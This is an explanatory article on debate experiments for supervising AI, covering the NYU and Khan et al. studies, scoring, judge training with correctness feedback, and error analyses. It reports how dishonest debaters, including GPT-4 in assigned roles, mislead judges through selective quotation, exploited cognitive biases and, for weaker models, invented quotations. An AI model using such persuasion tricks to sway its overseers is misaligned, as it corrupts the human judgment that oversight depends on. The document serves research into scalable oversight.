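# Training human judges with correctness feedback in debate experiments

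## How debate experiments work and why judges are told the answer

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check them. Two systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either reads the argument and decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI, in *AI safety via debate*, to address a weakness in training AI by human approval. A person who cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one will reward both. In a debate, that person at least has the help of an opposing system that gains by exposing the error.

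Researchers have since run debates in front of human judges. In some of these experiments, judges receive correctness feedback, meaning they learn the correct answer after giving a verdict. The two main studies that used it are *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), which gave feedback after every debate, and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which gave it only during a short training phase. Neither team designed its study to measure how feedback affected judges, so readers have to infer the effect from results collected for another purpose.

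### The central bet

In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, two debaters see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. The judge then names a winner, and the other debater loses. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a debater whose only goal is to win does best by telling the truth, and a system that trains by debating copies of itself should become more honest. Irving and colleagues treat whether the claim holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

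This hope rests on the opponent's ability to choose which part of the argument to examine. Suppose two debaters disagree about how many prime numbers there are below a billion, which is too many for the judge to count. A debater who gives a false total must also give a false count for either the lower or the upper half of the range, since the two counts have to add up to the total. The opponent points to the half with the false count, and the first debater has to divide that half in turn. After about thirty divisions, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test without having seen most of the argument.

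Irving and colleagues make the same point using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computation they require. Suppose a judge H can check a statement in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps. Working alone, H can answer the problems in the class P. With one adviser who supplies an answer to check, H can answer those in the class NP. With two debaters who make one statement each, the opening debater wins on question q if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, that is, if there is a statement x that H accepts whatever reply y the opponent makes. Each further statement adds another ∃ ("there is") or ∀ ("for all"). If the debate's length can grow with the question, debate can resolve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes. The result assumes perfect debaters and a judge who checks without error, and Irving and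 colleagues offer it only as an analogy.

Real debaters fall short of this. In the prime-counting example, the honest side has to know the true counts, and finding them could take an exponential amount of work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest side can always succeed in a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who may use exponentially many. Michael and colleagues describe another difficulty, which OpenAI researchers encountered around 2020 in human debates on physics questions. A dishonest debater could build an argument out of so many pieces that neither side could confidently say which piece was wrong, although both knew the argument was wrong. Michael and colleagues did not find this to be a significant problem in their own debates, but those were about short stories, where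 a quotation could often settle a dispute.

Irving and colleagues worried that human judges rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate about a detective mystery. In most of the debates, the researchers had altered one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for instance by padding them or adding empty jargon. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points toward the altered side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The team had kept only alterations that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the figure applies to manipulations chosen because they seemed likely to work. Even so, it gives reason to worry that debaters trained to win may exploit judges'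 biases.

Other recent evidence supports the bet on human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which still left more than two in five verdicts wrong. Irving and colleagues list several possible remedies if human judges turn out not to be good enough. One is that people might learn to judge better through teaching or practice, and correctness feedback is the most direct way to try this.

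### A hidden-passage debate from question to verdict

A debate experiment needs debaters with an advantage over the judge, and questions whose answers the experimenter already knows. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see, so that knowing more stands in for thinking better. The hidden-passage task applies this idea to reading comprehension. The debaters can read a story, while the judge sees only the question, two possible answers and whatever the debaters choose to quote.

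Both main studies took their questions from QuALITY, a public dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts. They used only questions about science fiction stories, so that judges could not answer from general knowledge. They also chose hard questions, which most readers got wrong after skimming the story for 45 seconds but all readers with unlimited time got right. The researchers kept two of each question's four options, the correct one and the wrong one that earlier readers had marked as the best distractor.

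In an invented example, two debaters argue about why Dobbs, the foreman of a mining colony in a story, leaves the landing beacon dark while a ship passes overhead. Answer A is that he wants the ship to miss the colony, and answer B is that the beacon has run out of power. A is correct, so the debater assigned to defend A is the honest debater and the one assigned B is the dishonest debater. The judge does not know which debater is honest, and she starts with a credence (the probability she gives to an answer) of 50% for each answer.

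The debaters write their opening statements without seeing each other's. The honest debater says that Dobbs was hiding and quotes him saying "Let them go by." The dishonest debater says that the beacon was failing and quotes the line "The cell was down to nine percent, and Dobbs swore at it." Software confirms that both quotations are in the text. The line about the cell is more concrete, and the judge moves to 60% for B. She asks whether nine percent was enough to light the beacon. The honest debater quotes the sentence "Nine percent would burn for a week." The dishonest debater replies, without a quotation, that Dobbs was saving power for the winter. The judge moves to 90% for A and ends the debate. The screen then shows her that A was correct.

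The labels "honest" and "dishonest" refer only to which answer a debater was assigned. The dishonest debater in the example quoted accurately, and an honest debater may misread the story or overstate the case. In the original game, the debaters choose their own answers and may even agree, so nobody has to defend a falsehood. In experiments, one side is assigned the wrong answer to test whether the right one wins.

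The software check on quotations is important because, as Khan and colleagues point out, without it the dishonest debater could make up another story in which the wrong answer is true, and the judge couldn't tell. Hiding the passage also matters, since a judge who knows as much as the debaters can ignore the debate and answer from her own knowledge. The task does not include a gap in reasoning ability between debaters and judge. Interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving asked, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" A judge who copes with debaters who have read something she has not may cope less well with debaters who reason better than she does.

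### Consultancy as the comparison

Michael and colleagues devised consultancy as a baseline for debate. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer, which is correct half of the time. The judge asks questions and then decides. The consultant gets twice as much space per turn as a debater, so that the judge has about the same amount to read as in a debate.

The researchers meant the single-expert setup as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its outputs. In both, one person deals with one expert whose reliability is unknown. An ordinary AI system is presumably right more than half the time, but using an expert who is right half the time gives the judge the same starting odds as a debate between two answers.

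In the Dobbs story, a consultant who had to defend B would quote the line about nine percent and not mention the week. The judge could ask for evidence on the other side and get none, but she couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding a passage or had nothing to hide. Khan and colleagues describe this difficulty in their own consultancies. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.25% before to 48.75% after, a difference well within chance.

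### Reasons to reveal the answer, and reasons not to

Michael and colleagues explain in a footnote that they told judges the correct answer so that judges would adjust their strategy after a mistake. They wanted to get as close as they practically could, with limited data, to the Nash equilibrium between humans in debate. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. It matters because the central hypothesis about debate concerns what happens once everyone has found their best way to play. If a judge falls for a trick in her third debate but would never fall for it again, researchers learn more about beginners than about debate. A program can play itself millions of times until such mistakes disappear, but people judge only a few dozen debates, and a judge who never learns that she was fooled has little reason to change her strategy.

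According to the same footnote, such feedback "will not necessarily be available" when AI systems debate in training or when people use a debate system. This is a serious limit, because there would be little need for the debate if somebody already had the correct answer.

Irving and colleagues had run into the same problem in their first small experiment, in which both the debaters and the judge were programs. The debaters saw a handwritten digit, claimed different labels for it, and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that could not see the rest. The researchers trained the judge on random pixels before the debates and did not update it afterward. They wrote that training it alongside the debaters would have assumed knowledge of the truth where debate is supposed to work without it. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random and 88.9% when the debaters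 chose them.

Comparisons between debate and consultancy are also cleaner when the judge's skill stays constant. Khan and colleagues withheld feedback after training "to reduce learning effects", which can bias the results. For example, if a judge improves steadily from 70% to 80% accuracy over forty sessions, and the first twenty are debates and the last twenty are consultancies, she will average 72.5% on debate and 77.5% on consultancy. Consultancy will look five points better even though only her skill changed. Mixing the order removes that bias, but each average still combines results from different skill levels. Withholding the answers doesn't keep her skill completely constant either, because people pick up habits from practice alone.

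Some experimenters avoid the problem by using each judge only once. Carro and colleagues did this to keep one debate from influencing the next. Liu and colleagues did the same, apart from a practice round with immediate feedback. The drawback is that every judge in such a study is close to a beginner.

### What feedback could change

Suppose the judge in the Dobbs story had stopped after the opening statements, chosen B and then learned that she was wrong. She might decide to ask for the surrounding lines next time, to be less confident after one round, or to trust debaters less in general. She might also conclude that this debater relies on one vivid quotation when his case is weak. The same feedback supports all four lessons, which correspond respectively to changes in accuracy, calibration, general trust and knowledge of particular debaters.

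Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, and calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often she is right. Either can improve without the other. A judge who goes from 70% to 80% correct becomes less well calibrated if her average confidence climbs from 70% to 95%. A judge who is right 70% of the time becomes better calibrated, with no gain in accuracy, if she stops saying 90% and starts saying 70%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment in which people judged claims about COVID-19, and some grew more confident while remaining wrong. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the debate or consultancy, confidence grew more with consultancy than with debate (20.0% against 9.9%).

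General trust is how readily a judge believes any debater. A change in it may not affect accuracy in debate, because a judge who doubts both sides equally must still pick one and may pick the same one as before. In consultancy, the same doubt would lead her to reject more wrong answers but also more right ones. Knowledge of particular debaters is familiarity with how a certain person or model behaves when defending a wrong answer. It can raise accuracy while those debaters remain, but can become useless or misleading when new ones replace them.

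## The New York University experiment, with feedback after every debate

Michael and colleagues ran their experiment at New York University (NYU), where an earlier attempt at debate had given disappointing results. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues let judges look at a story for a limited time and compared their verdicts with and without written arguments for each answer. When judges had little incentive to abstain, they chose correctly 74.8% of the time with the story and some quotations, and 72.2% of the time when they also had two rounds of arguments. The difference was not statistically significant.

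Michael and colleagues think three changes helped: hiding the story completely, letting the judge question the debaters, and letting each debate run as long as the judge wanted. They also revealed the correct answer after every debate, but they do not list this among the likely reasons for their better results.

### Participants and timing

Nineteen people took part as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the NYU debate team with at least a year of competitive debating experience. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) recalled hiring half of the team. Six other participants were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years of study in Jewish legal reasoning. Most of these judges were therefore used to weighing arguments before they received any feedback, and people without that background might learn from the feedback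 at a different rate.

Because participants shared the roles, judges learned from debating as well as from judging. Someone who had won as the dishonest debater by cutting a quotation short would know to look for the same trick when judging. The effects of debating and judging experience can't be separated in the results.

After pilots in autumn 2022, the team collected 413 sessions between February and August 2023. In the first months, all sessions were debates between humans. The team developed consultancy in June and added OpenAI's GPT-4 as a debater and consultant in July, but all judges were still human. New participants joined during the spring and summer. The conditions therefore differ in timing and participants as well as format.

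### From opening credence to group review

The judge began each session by reading the question and giving an opening credence. In 91% of debates, this credence was between 45% and 55%. Each debater then wrote an opening statement of up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge saw neither statement until both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have given them away.

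The judge replied with comments or questions, gave new credences, and either stopped or accepted a small penalty for another round. The debaters could see the credences and adjust their arguments accordingly. A chart showed the judge the score that the current credences would earn if A was correct and if B was correct, so the judge could see how much being confidently wrong would lower the score before committing to a verdict.

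When the judge ended the debate, all participants saw the correct answer and filled in a survey. Judges answered the question "How would you explain why you got the right/wrong answer in this debate?" and rated, from 1 to 5, how sound their reasoning had been given the information they had. They could therefore report that they had reached a correct verdict for a bad reason, or that a wrong verdict had been reasonable. Participants also guessed who else had been in the session. The platform revealed the names once they submitted the form, so a judge could then connect a winning or losing argument with a particular person.

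The researchers ranked participants on separate leaderboards for judging, honest debating and dishonest debating, and asked them to maximize their average score in each role. Pay was hourly and did not depend on score.

The team also held group sessions to review debates that had gone wrong and discuss how to do better. By the time these became regular, participants already had considerable experience judging human debates. They mostly discussed consultancies and AI debaters, which were newer to them, and their advice was often specific to those settings. The sessions therefore probably explain little of the judges' performance in the earlier human debates.

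Revealing the answer to one question about a story could give away the answer to another, so each participant could judge only one question per story, and the group could discuss a story only after everyone had finished with it. Each judge learned the answer immediately, but some group discussions must have taken place well after the debates.

Besides learning whether their verdicts were correct, judges received a score and a ranking, had to explain their verdicts, and later discussed some of them with colleagues. No comparison group judged without these additions, so the study cannot show how much any of them contributed.

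### How the score works

Michael and colleagues scored each judge with the formula

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the judge's final credence in the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is 0, for complete confidence in the correct answer with no extra rounds. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores log₂(0.5) = −1.

One of the debates the researchers chose as illustrations is about *The Cool War*, a story in which a Soviet spy named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cuban agents. The honest debater argued that Pashkov wanted scapegoats for his own plans, while the dishonest debater argued that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge's credence in the correct answer started at 50%, fell to 30% after the opening statements, rose to 60% after the second round and reached 99% after the third. The judge chose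 to continue twice, so the score was log₂(0.99) − 0.10 = −0.11. (An appendix to the paper defines t as the number of turns taken, which would make the score −0.16.) Stopping after the opening statements would have given log₂(0.3) = −1.74. A final credence of 99% in the wrong answer would have given −6.64 before the deduction for length.

In a consultancy on the same question, a human consultant defended the wrong answer for eleven rounds. The judge ended with 40% credence in the correct answer and scored log₂(0.4) − 0.50 = −1.82, which is worse than if the judge had stopped at 50% before the consultant wrote anything.

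The formula is a proper scoring rule, meaning that judges get the highest expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a judge thinks answer A has a 70% chance of being correct. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × log₂(0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3) = −0.88, while exaggerating to 90% gives −1.10. The loss of 0.22 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the belief and the report, which is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so any misreporting lowers the expected score. The deduction for length does not affect this because it is the same whichever answer is correct.

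The researchers chose the penalty of 0.05 to give judges a reason to continue until they were very confident or expected to learn little more. A judge's expected score is −0.47 at 90% confidence and −0.40 at 92%, so another round is worth the penalty even if it raises confidence by only two percentage points. Judges still often stopped too early. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges were also put off by the time and effort of another round, which the researchers had not taken into account.

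### Accuracy, and how much judges differed

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Judges were more accurate in human debates than in human consultancies, and they needed fewer rounds. The evidence for the difference in accuracy is moderate. A gap this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time if the two formats were equally good (p = 0.04), and an analysis that allowed for differences between judges gave almost the same result (p = 0.049). The two AI conditions did not differ significantly in accuracy from each other or from the human conditions. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human debaters and consultants, and it often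 repeated passages it had already used.

Because the consultancies came later, changes in judges' skill may also have distorted this comparison. People who had judged debates since the winter had months of practice by the time consultancies began, so the ten-point gap could understate the advantage of debate. New recruits who judged consultancies with little practice would have the opposite effect. The analysis that allowed for differences between judges does not resolve this, because it assumed that each judge's skill within a format stayed constant.

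Judges' accuracy varied widely. The top half were each right at least 90% of the time, and the top two were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them. Those two were authors of the study and knew the task unusually well, so their record is weak evidence of what feedback does for an ordinary participant.

Some of the variation must also be luck. The 154 human debates come to about eight per participant, and someone with an 84% chance of being right in each debate would get all eight right about a quarter of the time. The statistical model that Michael and colleagues fitted implies a narrower range of underlying skill. Calculations from the model's published values put a typical judge's accuracy in human debates at about 86%, and that of judges one standard deviation above and below at about 90% and 79%.

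Even a perfect judge would probably not reach 100% accuracy, because some questions in the dataset are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct. The researchers estimated a ceiling of about 92.5% from question ratings by the debaters, who had read the stories. The true ceiling could be higher, because the debaters may sometimes have guessed which answer the question writer intended even when they disagreed with it.

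### Why judges got human debates wrong

The researchers read every human debate that ended in a wrong verdict and labeled the causes. Their percentages are consistent with a total of 24 such debates and add up to more than 100% because a wrong verdict could have several causes. The last column of the table below is an assessment based on what a judge could work out from the debate after learning the correct answer, and is not a result of the study.

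| Cause | Share of wrong debates | Could a right-or-wrong signal teach the judge to avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge ended after one round | 25% | Yes |
| Judge ended immediately after changing sides | 8% | Yes |
| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% | Partly |
| Dishonest debater played on a false intuition | 29% | Partly |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | Partly |
| Judge relied on debaters' superficial behavior | 13% | Partly |
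| Rhetoric or style swayed the judge | 8% | Partly |
| Honest debater made poor use of the evidence | 46% | No |
| Honest debater did not respond to the opponent | 21% | Very little |
| Honest debater said something false and the opponent exposed it | 8% | No |
| Debate was hard to follow | 4% | Very little |
| Question or marked answer was faulty | 13% | No |
| Question turned on slight differences in meaning | 8% | Very little |
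| Answer required a large inference beyond the text | 4% | Very little |

*Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, a study of interns diagnosing chest X-rays, distinguishes performance feedback, which only reveals mistakes, from information feedback, which teaches people how to correct their reasoning. The researchers expected both kinds to improve calibration, but only information feedback to improve the diagnostic process. Revealing the correct answer at the end of a debate is performance feedback. To learn more from it, the judge has to find out what went wrong, which is much easier for some errors than for others.

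Stopping too early is the easiest error to correct, since the judge knows how many rounds there were and can wait longer next time. In a debate about a story called *The Avenger*, one judge moved to 70% for the wrong answer after the opening statements and stopped there, though the judge commented that this was not something to do normally in the first round. Judges stopped after one round or right after changing their minds in eight of the 24 debates they got wrong. If they had waited and then reached the right answer in all eight, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%. That is an upper limit, because another round would not always have changed the verdict.

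Judges who stop early are often right, so feedback on correctness can reinforce the habit. In a debate about *The Five Hells of Orion*, the judge put 99% on one answer after a single round, reasoning that a prisoner would not feel excited, and was correct. The feedback encouraged the same habit that had led the other judge to a wrong verdict. *Effects of different feedback types on information integration in repeated monetary gambles* describes a similar problem with lotteries, where a poor choice can still win. People in those experiments learned quickly when the researchers told them whether they had made the better choice, but the results of the gambles helped them much less. The equivalent for debate judges would be to hear that they had stopped too soon, even when their verdict was right. Michael and colleagues propose making judges wait at least one more round after the opening statements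 or after a change of mind, which would not require the judges to learn anything.

**Inattention** is harder to correct through feedback alone. A judge who learns that the verdict was wrong can reread the debate to find the argument that would have settled it, and the survey gave judges a reason to do so. But the feedback doesn't identify that argument, and "read more carefully" is vague advice for the next debate. In the debate about Pashkov, the judge first turned against the honest debater for not mentioning weapons, although that debater's opening statement had quoted a line about "a cache of small arms". The honest debater pointed this out in the next round, and the judge apologized. The extra round corrected the mistake before the judge learned the correct answer, so a judge who learns to wait for another round may also make fewer mistakes from inattention.

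False intuitions are hard to correct with feedback because each debate is about a new story. Learning that one character's motive was unexpected does not help a judge predict another character's. However, the habit of asking for evidence whenever an answer seems obviously right could carry over from one story to the next.

Poor use of evidence by the honest debater was the most common cause, and the judge usually has no way to detect it. If the honest debater overlooked a decisive passage, the judge still doesn't see it after the correct answer is revealed. The verdict may have been the best one possible on the evidence the judge saw, so a judge who tries to learn from the loss could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

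A debate about *Jupiter's Joke* shows how this can happen. The honest debater misread where some stolen emeralds were at the start of the story, and the opponent proved the mistake with a quotation. The judge took the mistake for a lie, noted that it was the second from the same debater, and voted for the wrong answer with 90% confidence. On learning the result, a judge might become more forgiving when debaters say false things. This could help when debaters make honest mistakes, but it would also make it easier for debaters to lie successfully.

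Faulty questions can also produce misleading feedback. One question, about a story called *Rx*, concerned the specialties of two doctors. One debater quoted the text to show that they were medicine and surgery, which was neither of the available answers. The judge gave 60% to "Unknown" and was told "Correct!" The researchers had told judges to predict which answer the question writer had marked as correct, so the feedback was right by the rules of the task, but it did little to teach the judge how to find the truth from evidence.

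Debaters can learn to avoid some of the errors that judges cannot. Honest debaters also saw the result and explained in the survey why they thought they had won or lost, and they knew the story well enough to recognize a quotation they should have used. Feedback could therefore raise judge accuracy by improving the honest debaters, even if the judges did not change. It could also lower accuracy by teaching dishonest debaters what works. Any change in accuracy over the seven months would reflect the combined effects of learning by judges and by both kinds of debaters.

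The research team has expressed different views on how much room for improvement remains. Michael and colleagues write that further judge training or stronger debaters should reduce the most common errors. Bowman (2023), a co-author of the study, was more cautious in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. He told a workshop that after such an intensive effort there might be few easy gains in accuracy left on these questions, and that human judges might have blind spots that no training can remove. The errors fit either view. Even with feedback after every debate, judges stopped too early in a third of the debates they got wrong. This could mean that feedback had not taught them to wait, or that most of these mistakes came in their first few debates. The error table does not include the dates that would show which is true.

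## Feedback on easy questions first, then none

Unlike the NYU team, Khan and colleagues gave their judges feedback only in the first week, on easy questions. They then ran experiments for eleven weeks without telling the judges whether their answers were right. The debaters were language models, so the judges never argued a side and could not learn a dishonest debater's tricks by practicing them.

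### A week of labeled practice

The researchers recruited 30 people at $35 an hour through Pareto, a platform that finds paid annotators by referral. They asked for fluent English and strong general reasoning, but not for debating experience, which most of the NYU judges had.

In the training week, each recruit answered 24 questions, six in each of four formats. In a static debate, the judge read a finished transcript of three rounds. In an interactive debate, the judge could comment or ask questions between rounds. Consultancy also had static and interactive versions, and in the static one GPT-4-Turbo had already questioned the consultant in the judge's place. After each question, recruits saw the correct answer and a score for their stated confidence. The score confused many of them, and the team later replaced it with a calibration game.

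Judges trained by Khan and colleagues practiced on twelve debates, and the NYU judges did not get much more practice. The 413 NYU sessions come to about 22 per participant, so the average judge was told the correct answer roughly as many times in both studies. The main differences were in timing and difficulty. An NYU judge who learned something from a mistake could try it on the next hard story and find out whether it worked, while a judge trained by Khan and colleagues could try it but would never learn the result.

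The format also left the judges less to learn, because every debate ran for three rounds and they couldn't end one too early. The fixed length was partly meant to prevent the early stopping seen at NYU.

### Choosing judges without using the answers

In the second week, the recruits judged another 24 hard questions about science fiction stories, without seeing the correct answers. The team then cut the group from 30 to 21 by removing everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges and everyone whose written explanations it rated low quality. A quarter of 30 is seven or eight people, so only one or two of the nine were removed for their explanations alone.

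Khan and colleagues had the answers and could have checked which recruits were most accurate. They used agreement instead because a team supervising AI systems on hard questions would not have the answers. Agreement can stand in for accuracy as long as most judges are usually right, because a judge who often disagrees with the majority is then often wrong. When the team later ranked the recruits by accuracy, the order was much the same.

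The method would fail if a dishonest debater fooled most of the judges, since the few who were not fooled would then look unreliable. The software reduced this risk by generating a new transcript for each judge, even when two judges had the same question in the same format, so one misleading argument could not deceive the whole group.

Because of this selection, the later results describe the better recruits. Nobody measured how the nine who left would have done in the main test, but suppose they would have averaged 75% in debate and the 21 who stayed averaged 88%. The full group would then have averaged about 84%, and four points of the reported accuracy would come from choosing judges rather than training them.

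### Why train on easy questions?

The training questions came from the easy part of QuALITY and were about articles from the magazine *Slate*. The team chose them because it wanted oversight methods that can "generalise from easy labelled data to hard unlabelled data". The team thought it important that judges never see the answer to a hard question.

Giving judges feedback on easy questions first, then none, is a reply to the objection that nobody would know the answers to the questions that need debate. If judging debates relies on general skills, such as noticing that a debater has dodged a question or that a quotation doesn't support the claim, judges could learn them on easy questions, where people have reliable answers, and then use them on hard ones. If judges learn only what easy questions are like, the training won't help them with hard ones.

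Machine learning researchers have studied the same problem in language models. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that a model given third-grade problems as examples did almost as well on college problems as one given college problems. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) is closer to debate. It argues that a model that learns to check answers on easy tasks might then supervise another model on hard tasks, because checking an answer is easier than producing one.

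Later work is less encouraging. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels and found that training at one level helped significantly less as the gap to the test level grew. This matters for the oversight argument because the gap between a question that people can check and one that only a far more capable system can answer may be very large. These studies are only an analogy for human judges, however. An adult already has years of experience weighing other people's claims, so 24 correct answers are more likely to adjust that skill than to create it.

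The gap in the human experiment is also hard to measure. QuALITY's labels reflect how hard a question is for someone skimming the text, but how hard it is for a debate judge depends more on how good a case the dishonest debater can make. A question that is easy for a reader could still produce a confusing debate.

The subject matter changed along with the difficulty, from journalism to fiction. For one question about a *Slate* article, judges had to decide why the author tells a story about his vehicle, and the correct answer is that he is making a point about the economy. A judge might guess this from knowing how magazine articles usually work. If so, the feedback would have rewarded guessing, which helps much less with a science fiction story. But any skill that carried over despite both changes would have to be fairly general.

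### What is missing from the comparison

The experiment can show that people who have seen answers only to easy questions can judge hard debates well, but not that seeing those answers helped. No group judged the same 24 questions without feedback, and Khan and colleagues report no test of the judges before training. No group trained on hard questions with feedback either, so the experiment can't show how much the judges lost by practicing on easy ones.

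The team did make this kind of comparison with AI judges. GPT-4-Turbo was about six percentage points more accurate as a judge when its instructions included a few past debates with the correct answers marked. Two to four examples were enough, and adding more did not help. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo gained nothing from the examples. The examples came from the NYU debates, which were about the same kind of hard science fiction questions as the test, so the result does not show that examples from easy questions would help a judge with hard ones.

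*GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* trained AI judges on 500 debates with the correct answers. As a further safeguard, it also trained a "blind" judge on the same questions and answers without the debates. If the blind judge had improved just as much, the training would have taught the judges which answers tend to be correct, not how to evaluate arguments. People can learn such patterns too, and the human experiment had no equivalent check on what judges learned during the training week.

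### The main test

The main test began on December 20, 2023 and lasted four weeks. Each of the 21 judges received 47 hard questions, and together they gave 953 verdicts, or about 45 each. The software rotated each question through the four formats across judges and randomized each judge's question order. Any improvement by the judges during the test would therefore have helped debate and consultancy about equally.

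Both debaters were GPT-4-Turbo. For each argument, the model wrote 16 drafts, and another copy of it, acting as a judge who had not read the story, picked the most persuasive one. Debaters could write up to 150 words per round and consultants up to 300.

Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. The advantage of debate was clear in the static format (p = 0.001) and only just significant in the interactive one (p = 0.048). Judges did no better in interactive debates, where they could ask questions, than in static ones, which they only read. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since a judge who can ask questions can direct the debaters to whatever she is unsure about.

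In a separate experiment in January, judges saw only the question and the two answers and were right 60% of the time. That is better than guessing, so the wording of the answers must have contained clues to the correct one. The 28-point gap between this figure and 88% is only a rough measure of what the debates added, because the 60% comes from a different set of 24 questions. The judges had also seen well over a hundred questions by then and may have become better at spotting a likely answer without arguments, but nobody tested them without debates at the start.

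The researchers read all 161 cases in which a judge chose wrongly. In debates, the most common cause was the honest debater's poor use of evidence, which contributed to 67% of the wrong verdicts. Usually the story contained a quotation that would have settled the question, but the honest debater did not use it. The judge's inattention contributed to 25% of the wrong verdicts. Judges were wrong in 12% of debates, so training that eliminated inattention would have raised accuracy by about three points at most. In consultancies, the judge's failure to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer contributed to 74% of the errors.

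Pooling the verdicts of several judges on the same question raised accuracy in debate to between 95% and 98% when the researchers gave more weight to confident judges. This was a larger gain than perfect attention could have produced. Each judge had read a different transcript, so the gain does not show that individual judges had a lot left to learn. Pooling could have canceled out the judges' own mistakes or made up for debates in which the honest side argued badly, and Khan and colleagues leave open which mattered more.

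### Ten experiments between November and January

Before the main test, the judges took part in seven smaller experiments while the team adjusted its methods. Two more experiments followed the main test. Judges received no feedback on correctness in any of the ten.

| Start date | Questions | Verdicts | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 9, 2023 | 32 | 567 | First trial with GPT-4, one draft per argument |
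| Nov 15 | 16 | 152 | GPT-4-Turbo, best of four drafts |
| Nov 16 | 16 | 170 | Instructions that encouraged debaters to clash |
| Nov 24 | 16 | 336 | Debaters revised drafts after criticism from another model; no consultancies |
| Nov 30 | 32 | 578 | Short arguments compared with long ones |
| Dec 7 | 16 | 318 | Equal reading length in debate and consultancy |
| Dec 12 | 16 | 241 | Interactive formats only |
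| Dec 20 | 47 | 953 | Main test, best of 16 drafts |
| Jan 10, 2024 | 24 | 480 | Question and answers only, no arguments |
| Jan 12 | 32 | 519 | Weaker debaters |

Accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92% in every experiment with GPT-4 models. Debate also beat consultancy each time the team compared them. The result is reassuring about debate because it held across different instructions and argument lengths.

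It is much less informative about the judges. The team used new questions in every experiment because people remember stories they have already judged, and it usually also changed the debaters or their instructions. Several experiments were also small. If half of the 152 verdicts in the second experiment were on debates, a group with a true accuracy of 88% would often score anywhere from 84% to 92% by chance.

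Little of the judges' experience came with feedback. The seven early experiments produced 2,362 verdicts, or about 112 per judge. Including the two weeks of training and selection, the average judge had seen around 160 debates and consultancies before the main test and had learned the correct answer in 24 of them. Any skill the judges had by late December could have come from those 24 answers, from practice without feedback, or from abilities they had before they joined.

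### The same judges with weaker debaters

In the last experiment, the team replaced GPT-4-Turbo with two less persuasive debaters. One was Anthropic's Claude 2.1, using the best of four drafts, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, using the best of 16. The team had ranked all three in an earlier tournament with AI judges, using Elo ratings, a measure of relative strength that comes from chess. A debater rated E₁ should beat one rated E₂ with probability

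1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141, Claude 2.1 had 79 and GPT-3.5 had −60. By the formula, Claude 2.1 should win about 41% of its debates against GPT-4-Turbo, and GPT-3.5 about 24%.

The human judges were less accurate with both of the weaker debaters than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models. By then they had judged an average of about 200 debates and consultancies, so their accuracy should have been at its highest if it depended mainly on experience. The quality of the debaters apparently mattered more, which fits the error analysis. In debates with AI judges, the weaker models were also more likely to invent quotations or repeat ones they had already used.

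This experiment also used new questions, which may have been harder, so the lower accuracy doesn't mean that the judges had become worse or that their training had failed, but it does show that a change in accuracy between experiments can come entirely from the debaters. The two weaker models also produced very similar results with human judges, despite the large gap between their ratings. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that people and language models find different things persuasive, so the ratings are only a rough guide to how a debater will do with a human judge.

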